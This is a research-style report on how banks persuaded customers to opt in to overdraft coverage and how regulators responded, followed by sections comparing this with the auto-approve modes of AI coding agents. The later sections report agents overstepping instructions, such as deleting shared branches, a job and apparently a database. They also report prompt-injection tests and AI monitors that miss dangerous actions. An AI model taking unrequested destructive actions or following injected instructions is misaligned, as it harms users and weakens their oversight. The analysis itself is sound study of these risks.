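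This model helps explain why requiring a separate notice and signature did not protect more of the heavy users. These requirements made opting in take slightly more effort, while banks' advertising encouraged customers to believe that coverage was a good deal. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that opting in was largely uninformed, although they accept that some frequent overdrafters may have learned from experience that coverage suited them.

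They did not measure what customers believed, however, and the theory has trouble explaining the heaviest users. Someone with more than ten overdrafts in six months has plenty of evidence about which kind of customer they are. These customers may instead have misunderstood the coverage, like the many people who thought opting in would keep their checks from bouncing. The theory more easily fits customers with no recent overdrafts, who accounted for about 60 percent of the opted-in accounts in the CFPB's 2013 data. The simple version also predicts that everyone without information will make the same choice. But about 84 percent of accounts stayed in the default, so customers must have differed in their beliefs, how easily they could become informed, or how much attention they gave the banks.

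### Sales pitches that leave out the price

If people decide by guessing, a bank can influence them through what it mentions. In *Unshrouding*, Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues (2018) tested this with Yapı Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks. The experiment included 108,000 customers who had an overdraft line on their checking accounts but had not used it in the previous three months. The line charged 60 percent annual interest, much more than a typical credit card.

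Between September and December 2012, the bank sent these customers randomly assigned text messages. Some reminded them that they had an overdraft line for "immediate cash needs" and did not mention the price. Others offered a 50 percent discount on overdraft interest, either alone or with a discount for using a debit card or paying bills automatically. A third set contained only the debit card or bill payment offers and did not mention overdrafts. The bank also varied how often and for how long it repeated the messages.

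About 31 percent of all customers overdrew during the experiment. The table shows how the messages changed that share, in percentage points. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Message | Compared with | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft reminder without a price | No mention of overdrafts | +0.9 | +0.1 to +1.7 |
| Any overdraft discount | Reminder without a price | −1.2 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
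| Overdraft discount alone | Reminder without a price | −0.7 | −1.7 to +0.3 |
| Overdraft and bill payment discounts | Reminder without a price | −1.4 | −2.4 to −0.4 |
| Overdraft and debit card discounts | Reminder without a price | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.7 |

Customers who received the reminder overdrew more often, while those offered half-price interest overdrew less often than the reminder group. A lower price normally increases demand, but Alan and colleagues think the discount reminded people of the cost of overdrafts, which they tend to underestimate or forget. The effect was strongest when the message also mentioned card purchases or bill payments, which can cause an overdraft. Discounts on those services did not reduce their use.

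Together, the first two rows imply that customers offered the discount overdrew about 0.3 points less often than customers whose messages never mentioned overdrafts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mentioning the price cancels the effect of a sales pitch than that it discourages overdrafts overall. Even the discount messages did not state the 60 percent rate, and the bank was unwilling to test a message that mentioned the price without discounting it. A plain statement of the rate might have had a larger effect.

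Customers might also have distrusted such a generous offer. Alan and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because distrust would not explain why the reminder increased overdrafts.

The results suggest that a bank has little reason to compete on the price of overdrafts, since even a large discount can reduce demand by drawing attention to the cost. They also help explain why American banks emphasized peace of mind in their advertising and said little about fees. But the Turkish customers already had overdraft lines, so the experiment measured how often they used them, not whether they would have consented to them. The effects were also small compared with the differences in opt-in rates between American banks, which could use phone calls and login screens as well as written messages.

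A single text had no detectable effect, and the effects of repeated texts faded within about two months after the campaign ended. A regulator that wanted to warn people about overdraft costs would therefore have to keep repeating the warning, while banks could continue to advertise that overdrafts are available. A bank seeking consent has an easier task because it needs to persuade the customer only once, and the consent remains in force after the effect of the sales pitch has faded.

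## What did regulators do about the persuasion, and what happened to fees?

The opt-in rule specifies what notice a bank must give and what counts as consent, but it sets few limits on persuasion. The CFPB also relied on the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, to challenge how banks sold overdraft coverage. It brought five main cases over opt-in practices between 2015 and 2023. It then tried to limit overdraft fees, but Congress repealed the limit before it took effect. By late 2026, banks' overdraft revenue was rising again.

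### Missing and doubtful consent

Regions Bank charged overdraft fees to customers who had never opted in. Many had linked their checking accounts to savings accounts or credit lines, and the bank had not asked them about card coverage. Cocheo reports in *CFPB sues TCF for overdraft program* that the CFPB fined Regions $7.5 million in April 2015. Regions had by then refunded customers about $49 million.

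In July 2016, the CFPB fined Santander Bank $10 million over the conduct of a telemarketing company it had hired. According to Cocheo, the company marketed overdraft coverage deceptively and enrolled some customers without their consent.

The CFPB's August 2020 case against TD Bank involved customers who had opened accounts in person between 2014 and 2018. The CFPB found that employees had described overdraft coverage as free or as part of the account, and had given some customers forms with enrollment already marked. Under the *Consent Order* (2020), TD agreed to pay $97 million to about 1.42 million customers, plus a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

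In December 2023, the CFPB found that Atlantic Union Bank employees had taken spoken consent from some customers before giving them the written notice. It ordered the bank to refund at least $5 million and pay a $1.2 million penalty.

All four banks accepted consent orders, so no court tested the CFPB's findings.

### How TCF sold coverage

The case against TCF National Bank reveals much more about how a campaign worked, because the CFPB sued and made public what it had learned from internal documents and former employees. TCF had about 360 branches in seven states. It earned little from credit cards and mortgages, so it depended on overdraft fees more than its competitors did. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2017), the bank estimated in late 2009 that the opt-in rule put $182 million of annual revenue at risk.

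TCF tested its pitch on customers. When they chose while looking at the notice, 33 percent opted in. When the bank asked them while they were agreeing to other account terms, 77 percent did. An internal memo also reported 99 percent success with a one-sentence explanation. The complaint does not give the number of customers or explain how TCF assigned them to each version, so the 44-percentage-point gap is imprecise. The test is still rare evidence that customers of the same bank responded very differently to the same offer depending on how the bank presented it.

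The bank adopted the more successful arrangement. An employee handed the new customer the notice, said it was federally required, and typically put it in a folder. The employee then printed the account agreement and pointed to four items that the customer had to initial to open the account. The opt-in choice came fifth. Employees were given a script to explain that initialing this item allowed TCF to pay overdrafts on ATM and everyday card transactions, but the script did not mention fees. Former employees testified that many customers assumed they had to initial this item too.

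In 2010, TCF branch managers could earn bonuses of up to $7,000, depending on branch size and how many customers opted in. TCF began phasing out the bonuses in early 2011, but around then some regional managers started requiring employees to get at least 80 percent of new customers to opt in. Company policy was that nobody should suffer for missing an opt-in target, but one former employee testified that TCF had put her on probation because only about half of her customers opted in. In Michigan, where the average opt-in rate was 78 percent, the state director blamed two managers' rates of about 58 percent on "overexplaining".

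If a customer hesitated, employees described emergencies, such as being stranded in a Minnesota winter without enough money for a car repair. They did not give examples of a $37 fee on a $4 purchase, which the bank regarded as over-explaining.

TCF employees phoned existing customers about "upcoming changes" that would limit the use of their cards, then asked whether they wanted the card to "continue to work as it does today". TCF treated a yes as a wish to opt in. The employee then usually read a short statement that included the $35 fee and asked the customer to confirm, but some scripts called for reading it only to customers who wanted to hear it. The CFPB argued that asking customers whether they wanted their cards to keep working the same way made coverage the default, contrary to the rule. The question closely resembles the appeals to keep existing coverage that Willis had found in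 other banks' letters.

By mid-2014, about 66 percent of TCF's checking customers had opted in, more than three times the average at other banks.

### The bank's defense

TCF denied wrongdoing. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2017), the bank argued that its documents gave customers all the information they needed. The notice stated the fee, and the account agreement labeled the opt-in section optional and stated in bold type that customers did not have to initial it. TCF also argued that the opt-in rule regulated written disclosures rather than conversations, and that the CFPB was applying new standards to old conduct.

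TCF's strongest evidence was its online opt-in rate. According to Cocheo, 60 percent of customers who opened accounts online between 2010 and 2016 opted in without speaking to an employee. The bank considered this close enough to its overall rate of 66 percent to show that its sales staff had not misled people. But the overall rate includes customers who already had accounts in 2010. The Michigan branches' rate of 78 percent is a better comparison, because the 80 percent target applied to new accounts. The 18-point difference suggests that the branch pitch had some effect, though people who open accounts online may differ from those who visit a branch.

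The online rate was also about three times the average at other banks. TCF's customers may have wanted coverage more than most people did, or its website, which the complaint does not examine, may have been persuasive too.

TCF also pointed out that only 341 of its 2.6 million customers complained about the opt-in decision between 2010 and 2015. This is weak evidence that the others understood the decision, because people who do not know they consented are unlikely to complain about how the bank obtained their consent. In Pew's surveys, about half of the people who had paid a card overdraft fee did not believe they had opted in.

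### What the court decided

In September 2017, a federal judge dismissed half of the CFPB's case against TCF. The District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) rejects both claims under Regulation E, which requires a bank to give customers a "reasonable opportunity" to consent. The CFPB argued that customers have no such opportunity unless they know what they are agreeing to. The judge interpreted the phrase more narrowly, as covering only the means of consenting, such as a form or a phone line, and TCF had provided those means.

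The judge allowed the claims of deceptive and abusive conduct to proceed. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, and abusive if it materially interferes with the customer's ability to understand the product's terms. TCF argued that its accurate written notice ruled out both. The judge disagreed, because a sales process can leave a misleading "net impression" even when the paperwork is accurate. However, these claims covered only new customers and conduct from July 21, 2011, when the 2010 act took effect, and much of TCF's effort came before that date.

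After the ruling, the opt-in rule did little to limit persuasion. A bank that provided the correct notice and an acceptable way to consent could comply with the rule even if its employees misled customers. To challenge what employees said, a regulator had to investigate the bank's sales practices and prove deception or abuse.

TCF settled in July 2018, so the CFPB never had to prove its case at trial. TCF told American Banker that it wanted to avoid a "protracted and expensive lawsuit" (*CFPB orders TCF to refund consumers for overdraft charges*, 2018). Under the *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2018), TCF agreed to pay $25 million to customers and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It also owed $5 million in penalties, of which $3 million went to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. The $30 million total equals about two months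 of the revenue TCF had considered at risk.

The settlement also barred TCF from setting opt-in quotas, punishing employees who missed them, or paying employees according to how many customers opted in. The bank had to write to current customers who had opted in before May 2015 and resend them the federal notice. It also had to ask credit reporting agencies to correct records of unpaid card overdraft fees and of the account closures those fees had caused.

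The OCC's *Consent Order* (2018) went further than the court, finding that between 2010 and 2013 TCF had left some new and existing customers with a deceptive impression of the coverage. It also found that the bank's written disclosures technically complied with Regulation E. TCF neither admitted nor denied these findings.

### Proof of consent

CFPB examiners found that some banks could not show that the customers they charged had opted in. The banks had written procedures for obtaining consent but no evidence that employees had followed them with each customer. In September 2024, the CFPB issued Circular 2024-05, *Improper Overdraft Opt-In Practices* (2024), which advised the agencies that enforce consumer law that a bank could be violating Regulation E if it had no proof of consent. Suitable proof included a signed or initialed form, a recording of the phone call, or a secure electronic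 signature.

Six banking associations asked the CFPB to rescind the circular. They objected that the Federal Reserve had never required a particular kind of record and that nothing in Regulation E supported the new demands (*ABA, associations urge CFPB to rescind circular on overdraft opt-in procedures*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

The associations had a point about older accounts. Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for only two years, but a customer's consent lasts until they revoke it. A bank could have lawfully discarded a 2010 consent form while still charging fees based on it. The CFPB acknowledged the two-year period but maintained that a missing record still suggested a customer had not opted in. The associations' complaint about the format was weaker, since the circular offered the three kinds of record as examples and allowed the format to vary.

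The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, in the same notice that ended its guidance on fees for purchases the balance had covered. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The opt-in rule remained in full effect after the withdrawal, as the lawyers Azel, Chaudoin and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Overdraft Practices Under Reg E*, and its requirements are still in the regulation's text in 2026. The lawyers also advise banks to keep clear records of consent, since state attorneys general and state regulators may bring cases even when the CFPB does not.

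### From consent to price

Beginning in late 2021, several large banks reduced overdraft fees without waiting for a new rule. Citi eliminated them in 2022, and Bank of America cut its fee from $35 to $10. Other banks charged no more than one fee a day, charged nothing for overdrafts below a threshold of at least $50, or gave customers until the end of the next business day to repay. These changes applied automatically, so they also helped people who had opted in without understanding the coverage.

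The CFPB (2024) links the cuts to its own increased scrutiny of overdraft fees in 2021. The timing is consistent with this, but competition among banks may also have contributed. The agency also published estimates of overdraft revenue for the whole market.

| Year | Estimated overdraft revenue |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $25 billion |
| 2011 | $12 billion |
| 2015 | $11.8 billion |
| 2019 | $12.6 billion |
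| 2020 and 2021 | more than $9 billion a year |
| 2022 | $9.1 billion |

Adjusted for inflation, revenue fell 37 percent between 2019 and 2022. Most of the decline came in 2020, before the banks changed their policies, when government payments during the pandemic raised people's balances and people used their debit cards less. The fee cuts probably helped keep revenue from recovering once those payments ended. By 2023, combined revenue from overdraft and NSF fees had fallen by nearly half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule* (2025). Revenue from other fees stayed flat from 2019 to 2023, so banks do not seem to have raised those fees to make up the loss.

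The first two rows of the table imply that revenue fell by about half after the opt-in rule took effect, while estimates from other sources put the fall at 15 to 19 percent. A fall of half would be surprising, because many of the customers who paid the most had opted in. The estimates for 2009 and 2011 are also uncertain, because overdraft revenue was not yet reported separately in those years. If the larger figure is right, the rule may have saved customers far more than the other sources indicate.

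After the cuts of 2021 and 2022, 68 percent of banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets still charged between $30 and $37 per overdraft. Their largest cost from overdrafts was unpaid balances. In data the CFPB collected from several banks during the first half of 2023, these losses averaged $5 for each overdraft that incurred a fee, while the average fee was $32.50.

### The 2024 rule and its repeal

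In December 2024, the CFPB adopted a rule that would have limited what these large institutions could earn from overdrafts. It narrowed the exception that had kept most overdraft fees outside truth-in-lending law since 1969. From October 2025, an institution could have chosen among three ways to comply:

- It could charge $5 per overdraft.
- It could charge a higher fee that only covered its own costs and losses.
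- It could charge more and treat the overdraft as a loan. It would then have to disclose an annual rate, put the debt in a separate credit account and let the customer repay manually. Overdrafts made with a debit card would also come under credit card rules, including a check that the customer could afford to repay.

The CFPB estimated that the rule would save customers up to $5 billion a year, which is close to the most it could have saved. Institutions of this size earned $6.16 billion from overdrafts in 2022, and cutting a $35 fee to $5, an 86 percent reduction, would have removed about $5.3 billion of that revenue.

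The rule would have kept the opt-in requirement but given banks much less reason to seek consent, because a bank that can only recover its costs gains little from persuading customers to opt in. The near disappearance of credit card over-limit fees suggests as much. Smaller institutions would have kept their fees, and so would still have had a reason to persuade customers.

Banking associations sued to block the rule. They argued that the CFPB had exceeded its authority, that the limit amounted to price control, and that customers would turn to payday loans. The Congressional Research Service cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found fee caps can reduce low-income people's access to bank accounts. Di Maggio and colleagues' study of payment ordering supports the concern about access but not the one about payday loans.

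Congress ended the dispute by repealing the rule before it took effect. The Senate voted for repeal in March 2025 and the House in April, using a fast-track procedure for rejecting new regulations. President Trump signed the repeal in May as Public Law 119-10. The CFPB now cannot issue a rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The statute does not define that phrase, and no court has interpreted it.

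### Fees in 2026

American banks collected $1.6 billion in overdraft fees in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years. That was 9.4 percent more than in the previous quarter and 23 percent more than in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Reuters article *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* (Gandel and Gillison, 2026). At that rate, annual fees would be about $6.4 billion, well below the CFPB's estimates for earlier years, though the two sources may not cover the same institutions.

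JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo together collected $590 million in overdraft revenue, about as much as the rest of the 20 largest banks combined. Since the first quarter of 2025, overdraft revenue had risen by 32 percent at JPMorgan, 17 percent at Wells Fargo and 49 percent at Bank of America, whose total was still only $55 million. The largest increase among the 50 biggest lenders was 200 percent, at First Citizens. Total overdraft revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was the lowest on record, which makes these increases look larger.

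One explanation is that banks have less to fear from the CFPB. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America told Gandel and Gillison that banks' overdraft charges could not be separated from events at the agency. *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) similarly argues this, citing a government audit that found the CFPB had started one enforcement action between April 2025 and October 2026, compared with about 29 a year previously. The agency also released Navy Federal Credit Union from an order to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees on purchases that members had enough money to cover.

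Their article in the newsletter Popular Information takes its figures for the recent rise in fees from Reuters, so it is not separate evidence of the increase. Repealing the $5 limit cannot have raised fees directly, because the limit never took effect, but it may have encouraged banks that had been holding back from raising them.

The other explanation is that more customers are running short of money. Inflation-adjusted wages had been falling since April, and Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, wondered whether overdrafts were an early sign of credit problems. But late payments on car loans and credit cards had barely changed in about a year. The large differences between banks also suggest that their policies matter, though their customers' finances may have changed differently too. The president of Moebs Services told Gandel and Gillison that a minority of banks were trying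 to bring in as much revenue as they could.

It is unclear whether banks have resumed campaigns to get customers to opt in. The Reuters totals combine card overdrafts, which require consent, with overdrafts on checks and automatic payments, which do not, so revenue can rise without any new opt-ins. Bank of America, for example, stopped charging for overdrafts on card purchases in 2010. Unless it has reversed that policy, its 49 percent increase must have come mainly from other kinds of payment. The CFPB's 2022 figures on opt-in rates predate the recent rise, so detecting a renewed campaign would require newer data.

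Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have said they will scrutinize the CFPB's oversight of banks. But any new fee limit similar to the repealed one would need legislation, which President Trump could veto.

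## How do AI agent products present their auto-approve modes?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding files, changing them and sending the result to someone. Many agents show the user an approval prompt before a risky step. Vendors also provide auto-approve modes, in which the agent takes some or all actions without asking. A user who turns one on gives up a protection, as a bank customer does by opting in to overdraft coverage.

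Vendors document approval settings most fully for coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Some of these agents ask for permission by default, but by late 2026 others started new users in an auto-approve mode.

### What an approval prompt protects against

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user wanted. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file (prompt injection). Or it may pursue a goal of its own.

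Anthropic adapted several examples from its incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked most similar.

An approval prompt stops such an action only if the user recognizes the danger, which the prompt may not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

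Some auto-approve modes remove nearly all checks, including Claude Code's bypassPermissions, Cursor's Run Everything and the Full access mode of OpenAI's Codex. Others replace the user with a second AI model that reviews risky actions. Anthropic calls this auto mode, while OpenAI and Cursor call it Auto-review. In Claude Code's version, the agent can read files and edit the current project without review, and the second model checks most other actions. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

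### Defaults and wording in three coding agents

The table compares the reviewed modes as documented in Anthropic's *Permission modes* and Cursor's *Run Modes*, both as of November 24, 2026, and OpenAI's Chinese-language page *权限* ("Permissions"), as of September 3.

| Product | Default | Description of the reviewed mode | Warning | How to return to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | "Eliminate permission prompts with auto mode" | It "does not guarantee safety" | Press Shift+Tab once, or change a setting for future sessions |
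| Cursor | Auto-review | "The safest useful setup for most people" | "The classifier can make mistakes" | Choose Allowlist in the settings |
| Codex | Ask for approval | "ChatGPT automatically reviews requests for additional access" | "Auto-review can make mistakes" | Use the permissions menu or type `/permissions` |

Anthropic reversed Claude Code's default within five months. It launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to enable it with a command, and it was off by default in the desktop app. On August 7, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. By November 24, the new default applied to interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan. Organizations that used Anthropic's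 configuration for American health privacy law still started in manual mode.

People who had never chosen a mode did not have to agree to the change. Claude Code showed them a notice the first time a session started in auto mode. People who had set a different default kept it, though on some plans Claude Code asked them once if they wanted to switch.

By November, Claude Code also offered auto mode inside its approval prompts. When the agent asked to run a command, one option was "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approved the command and changed the mode for the rest of the session. When the agent presented a plan, the first option was usually "Yes, and use auto mode". One press of Shift+Tab returned the session to manual mode, while switching from manual to auto usually took three. But a user who wanted prompts in every new session had to change a setting.

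Anthropic makes it much harder to turn off all checks. The command contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", and on first use the user must accept responsibility for what the agent does in a dialog box. If the user declines, the program closes. Once the user accepts, the dialog box doesn't appear in later sessions.

In September, OpenAI still recommended approval prompts as the starting point for most tasks. By default, the agent could already edit files in the current project and run routine commands there without asking. A new user of the desktop app had to enable Auto-review or Full access in the settings to make it appear in the permissions menu, then select it there. On May 26, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* labeled full access "not recommended". The command for it is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, but users can type `--yolo` instead.

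On May 22, 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped letting new users choose a mode called Ask Every Time. They could still get the same behavior by choosing Allowlist, in which the agent asks before running any command not on a list, and leaving the list empty. A week later, the company released Auto-review as the "recommended default". Its release notes, *Auto-review Run Mode*, promised "fewer approval prompts and safer execution", but a forum announcement with the same title described the mode as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advised people who wanted strict control to stay with Allowlist.

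### Cursor's ticked box

In the summer of 2026, Cursor added a pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" checkbox to its approval prompts. If a user left the box ticked and clicked Run to approve one command, Cursor also switched them to Auto-review for later commands. Paul_Boudreaux complained on Cursor's forum, in *Run mode not respected*, that this overrode the settings of people who had deliberately chosen Allowlist.

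Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that the checkbox was "an intentional nudge" to introduce the new mode. They conceded that pre-ticking it, and letting one approval change a global setting, was not clear enough on consent. Users could untick the box, which would then stay unticked, or choose "Stop suggesting Auto-review" from a menu. Anyone who had already switched had to change the mode back in the settings.

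In another forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported that Cursor had started running commands without approval and that one of them had deleted a database. The user had changed the mode back to Allowlist at least ten times without knowing what kept switching it. Only the user's own report supports the deletion, but another apparent employee explained the switching, writing that every approval with the box ticked changed the mode again. Someone defended the design in a third reply, arguing that Auto-review was "safer for most people who are on Allowlist today" and approve every command without thinking. Cursor's November documentation does not mention the checkbox, so it is unclear whether the company still uses it.

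Vendors differed in how actively they promoted their auto-approve modes. Codex did little more than offer Auto-review, which users had to look for in the settings in September. Anthropic promoted auto mode more actively by listing it among the answers to an approval prompt. Its largest step, though, was a new default, which required no persuasion because it applied automatically to people who had never chosen a mode. Cursor's checkbox came closest to a campaign. It appeared at the moment of approval and could return after a user had switched back, and people could accept it without noticing. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic gives figures for how many users switched through these prompts, and nothing in their documentation or the forum threads shows a vendor pursuing users outside the product, as banks did by phone and mail.

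### Other agents

The evidence on GitHub Copilot is thinner. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey of approval designs, describes two ways to avoid prompts in Copilot's command-line agent. Users can grant permission for a whole session at the start, or turn on a "YOLO mode" that skips all approvals. The survey ranks skipping all approvals as the least secure design it covers.

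Agents that act in a browser or in other apps also use approval prompts. As of August 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* listed three modes for the company's browser agent. Anthropic had renamed the most cautious one, in which the agent pauses before each action, from "Ask before acting" to "Manually approve". The new name describes work for the user rather than what the agent will do, though there is no evidence that the change affected anyone's choice.

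OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, as it stood on September 1, describes a card that may appear before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, with options such as "Deny" and "Allow once". Codex can also operate apps on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May, requests for access to those apps still went to the user when Auto-review was on.

### How often people skip the prompts

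Many Claude Code users were already avoiding approval prompts when the prompts were the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

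The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces text from the study, which covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as growing trust, but acknowledged that some users may have been adjusting the product because they preferred a more independent agent. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals changed, because people who use an agent hundreds of times may have wanted it to be more independent from the start.

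Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. According to Anthropic, this is because new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise work the user can undo, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion.

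In later figures from Anthropic's August announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which has almost no checks. The announcement also reported that 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which is a text instruction to the computer. These are very different decisions, so the 62 percent figure is a poor guide to how many people had given up prompts altogether. As of June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed almost anything, such as any program written in Python.

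*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain an action's effects contributed to 31. The reports do not show how much riskier automatic approval is, because they do not include how often people used each mode without trouble.

### The prompt-fatigue argument

Vendors say that manual approval often fails to protect users and that their auto-approve modes replace it with something better. An agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and most of the requests are harmless, so people learn that the answer is nearly always yes and stop reading. Fatigue doesn't affect a second model that reviews the actions instead, so it may catch dangerous ones that the user would have approved.

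*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) justifies OpenAI's mode by describing three ways that frustration with prompts creates danger. Some users switch to Full access, where the computer enforces no limits on the agent. Others write rules that allow far too much, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". The rest may approve commands they do not understand. Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for Cursor's mode in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, writing that after enough prompts "people stop reading carefully".

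In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, a reviewing model cut interruptions to the user from 720 to three over 10,000 actions. Of those actions, 9,280 stayed within limits that needed no approval, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

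Vendors justify auto-approve modes on grounds of productivity as well as safety. Trębacz and colleagues cite "large productivity costs" from agents that stop every few minutes. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models working for hours, and that business customers who use the mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive even without it.

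#### Do people really stop reading?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Testing for carelessness directly requires showing users a command they should refuse.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one of the approval prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Auto mode blocked a command the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the tester refused a command auto mode allowed in only six.

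Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance, since they refused only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. That fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects, but they would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

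The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. It may do even worse on the mistakes agents make in real work. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 such cases, in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

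In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. It intended the mode mainly for people who were skipping the prompts altogether. By August, it was making auto mode the default for users however carefully they reviewed actions, arguing that the mode was at least as safe as a typical user's review. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

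#### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also don't give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode, since only flagged sessions were compared.

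Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypassPermissions mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewing model made a larger difference in Codex, where 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with Full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. None of these comparisons included a person approving actions by hand, so they don't show whether approval prompts would have worked better or worse.

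#### What independent studies add

Independent research supports the claim that people become less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview study published in October 2026, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. This complicates Anthropic's interpretation of its February figures, since users could turn on an auto-approve mode because prompts have worn them down or because they have come to trust the agent.

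People may also be poor judges of their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that they could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but might not notice this as it happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that supervision is difficult partly because users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences.

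*From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code closely also examine the actions it submits for approval, or whether those who know more about security approve actions more carefully.

Even if constant prompts fail, a vendor could ask less often without handing nearly every decision to another model. According to the May survey of approval designs, Anthropic found that limiting what an agent could reach, and automatically approving actions within those limits, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. People also seem to engage more with some questions than others. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to take a single action, but 39 percent of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users do not simply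 approve everything.

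## How far does the comparison with overdrafts hold?

An agent's approval prompts are a protective default if they stay on unless the user turns them off. Willis argues that defaults are slippery when firms have a motive to move users off them and access to those users, and when the decision is confusing and users' preferences are unsettled. Vendors clearly have access to users. The evidence on the other conditions is mixed, and no published experiment appears to test whether any of them makes people switch to an auto-approve mode.

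### Do vendors gain when users switch?

An agent that does not stop for approval can do more work in a day. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Whether a vendor profits from the extra work depends on how it charges. When GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based billing, it said that a quick chat and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same under the old prices, and that it had absorbed much of the growing expense. A user who lets the agent run all night used to be expensive for GitHub, but now brings in more revenue.

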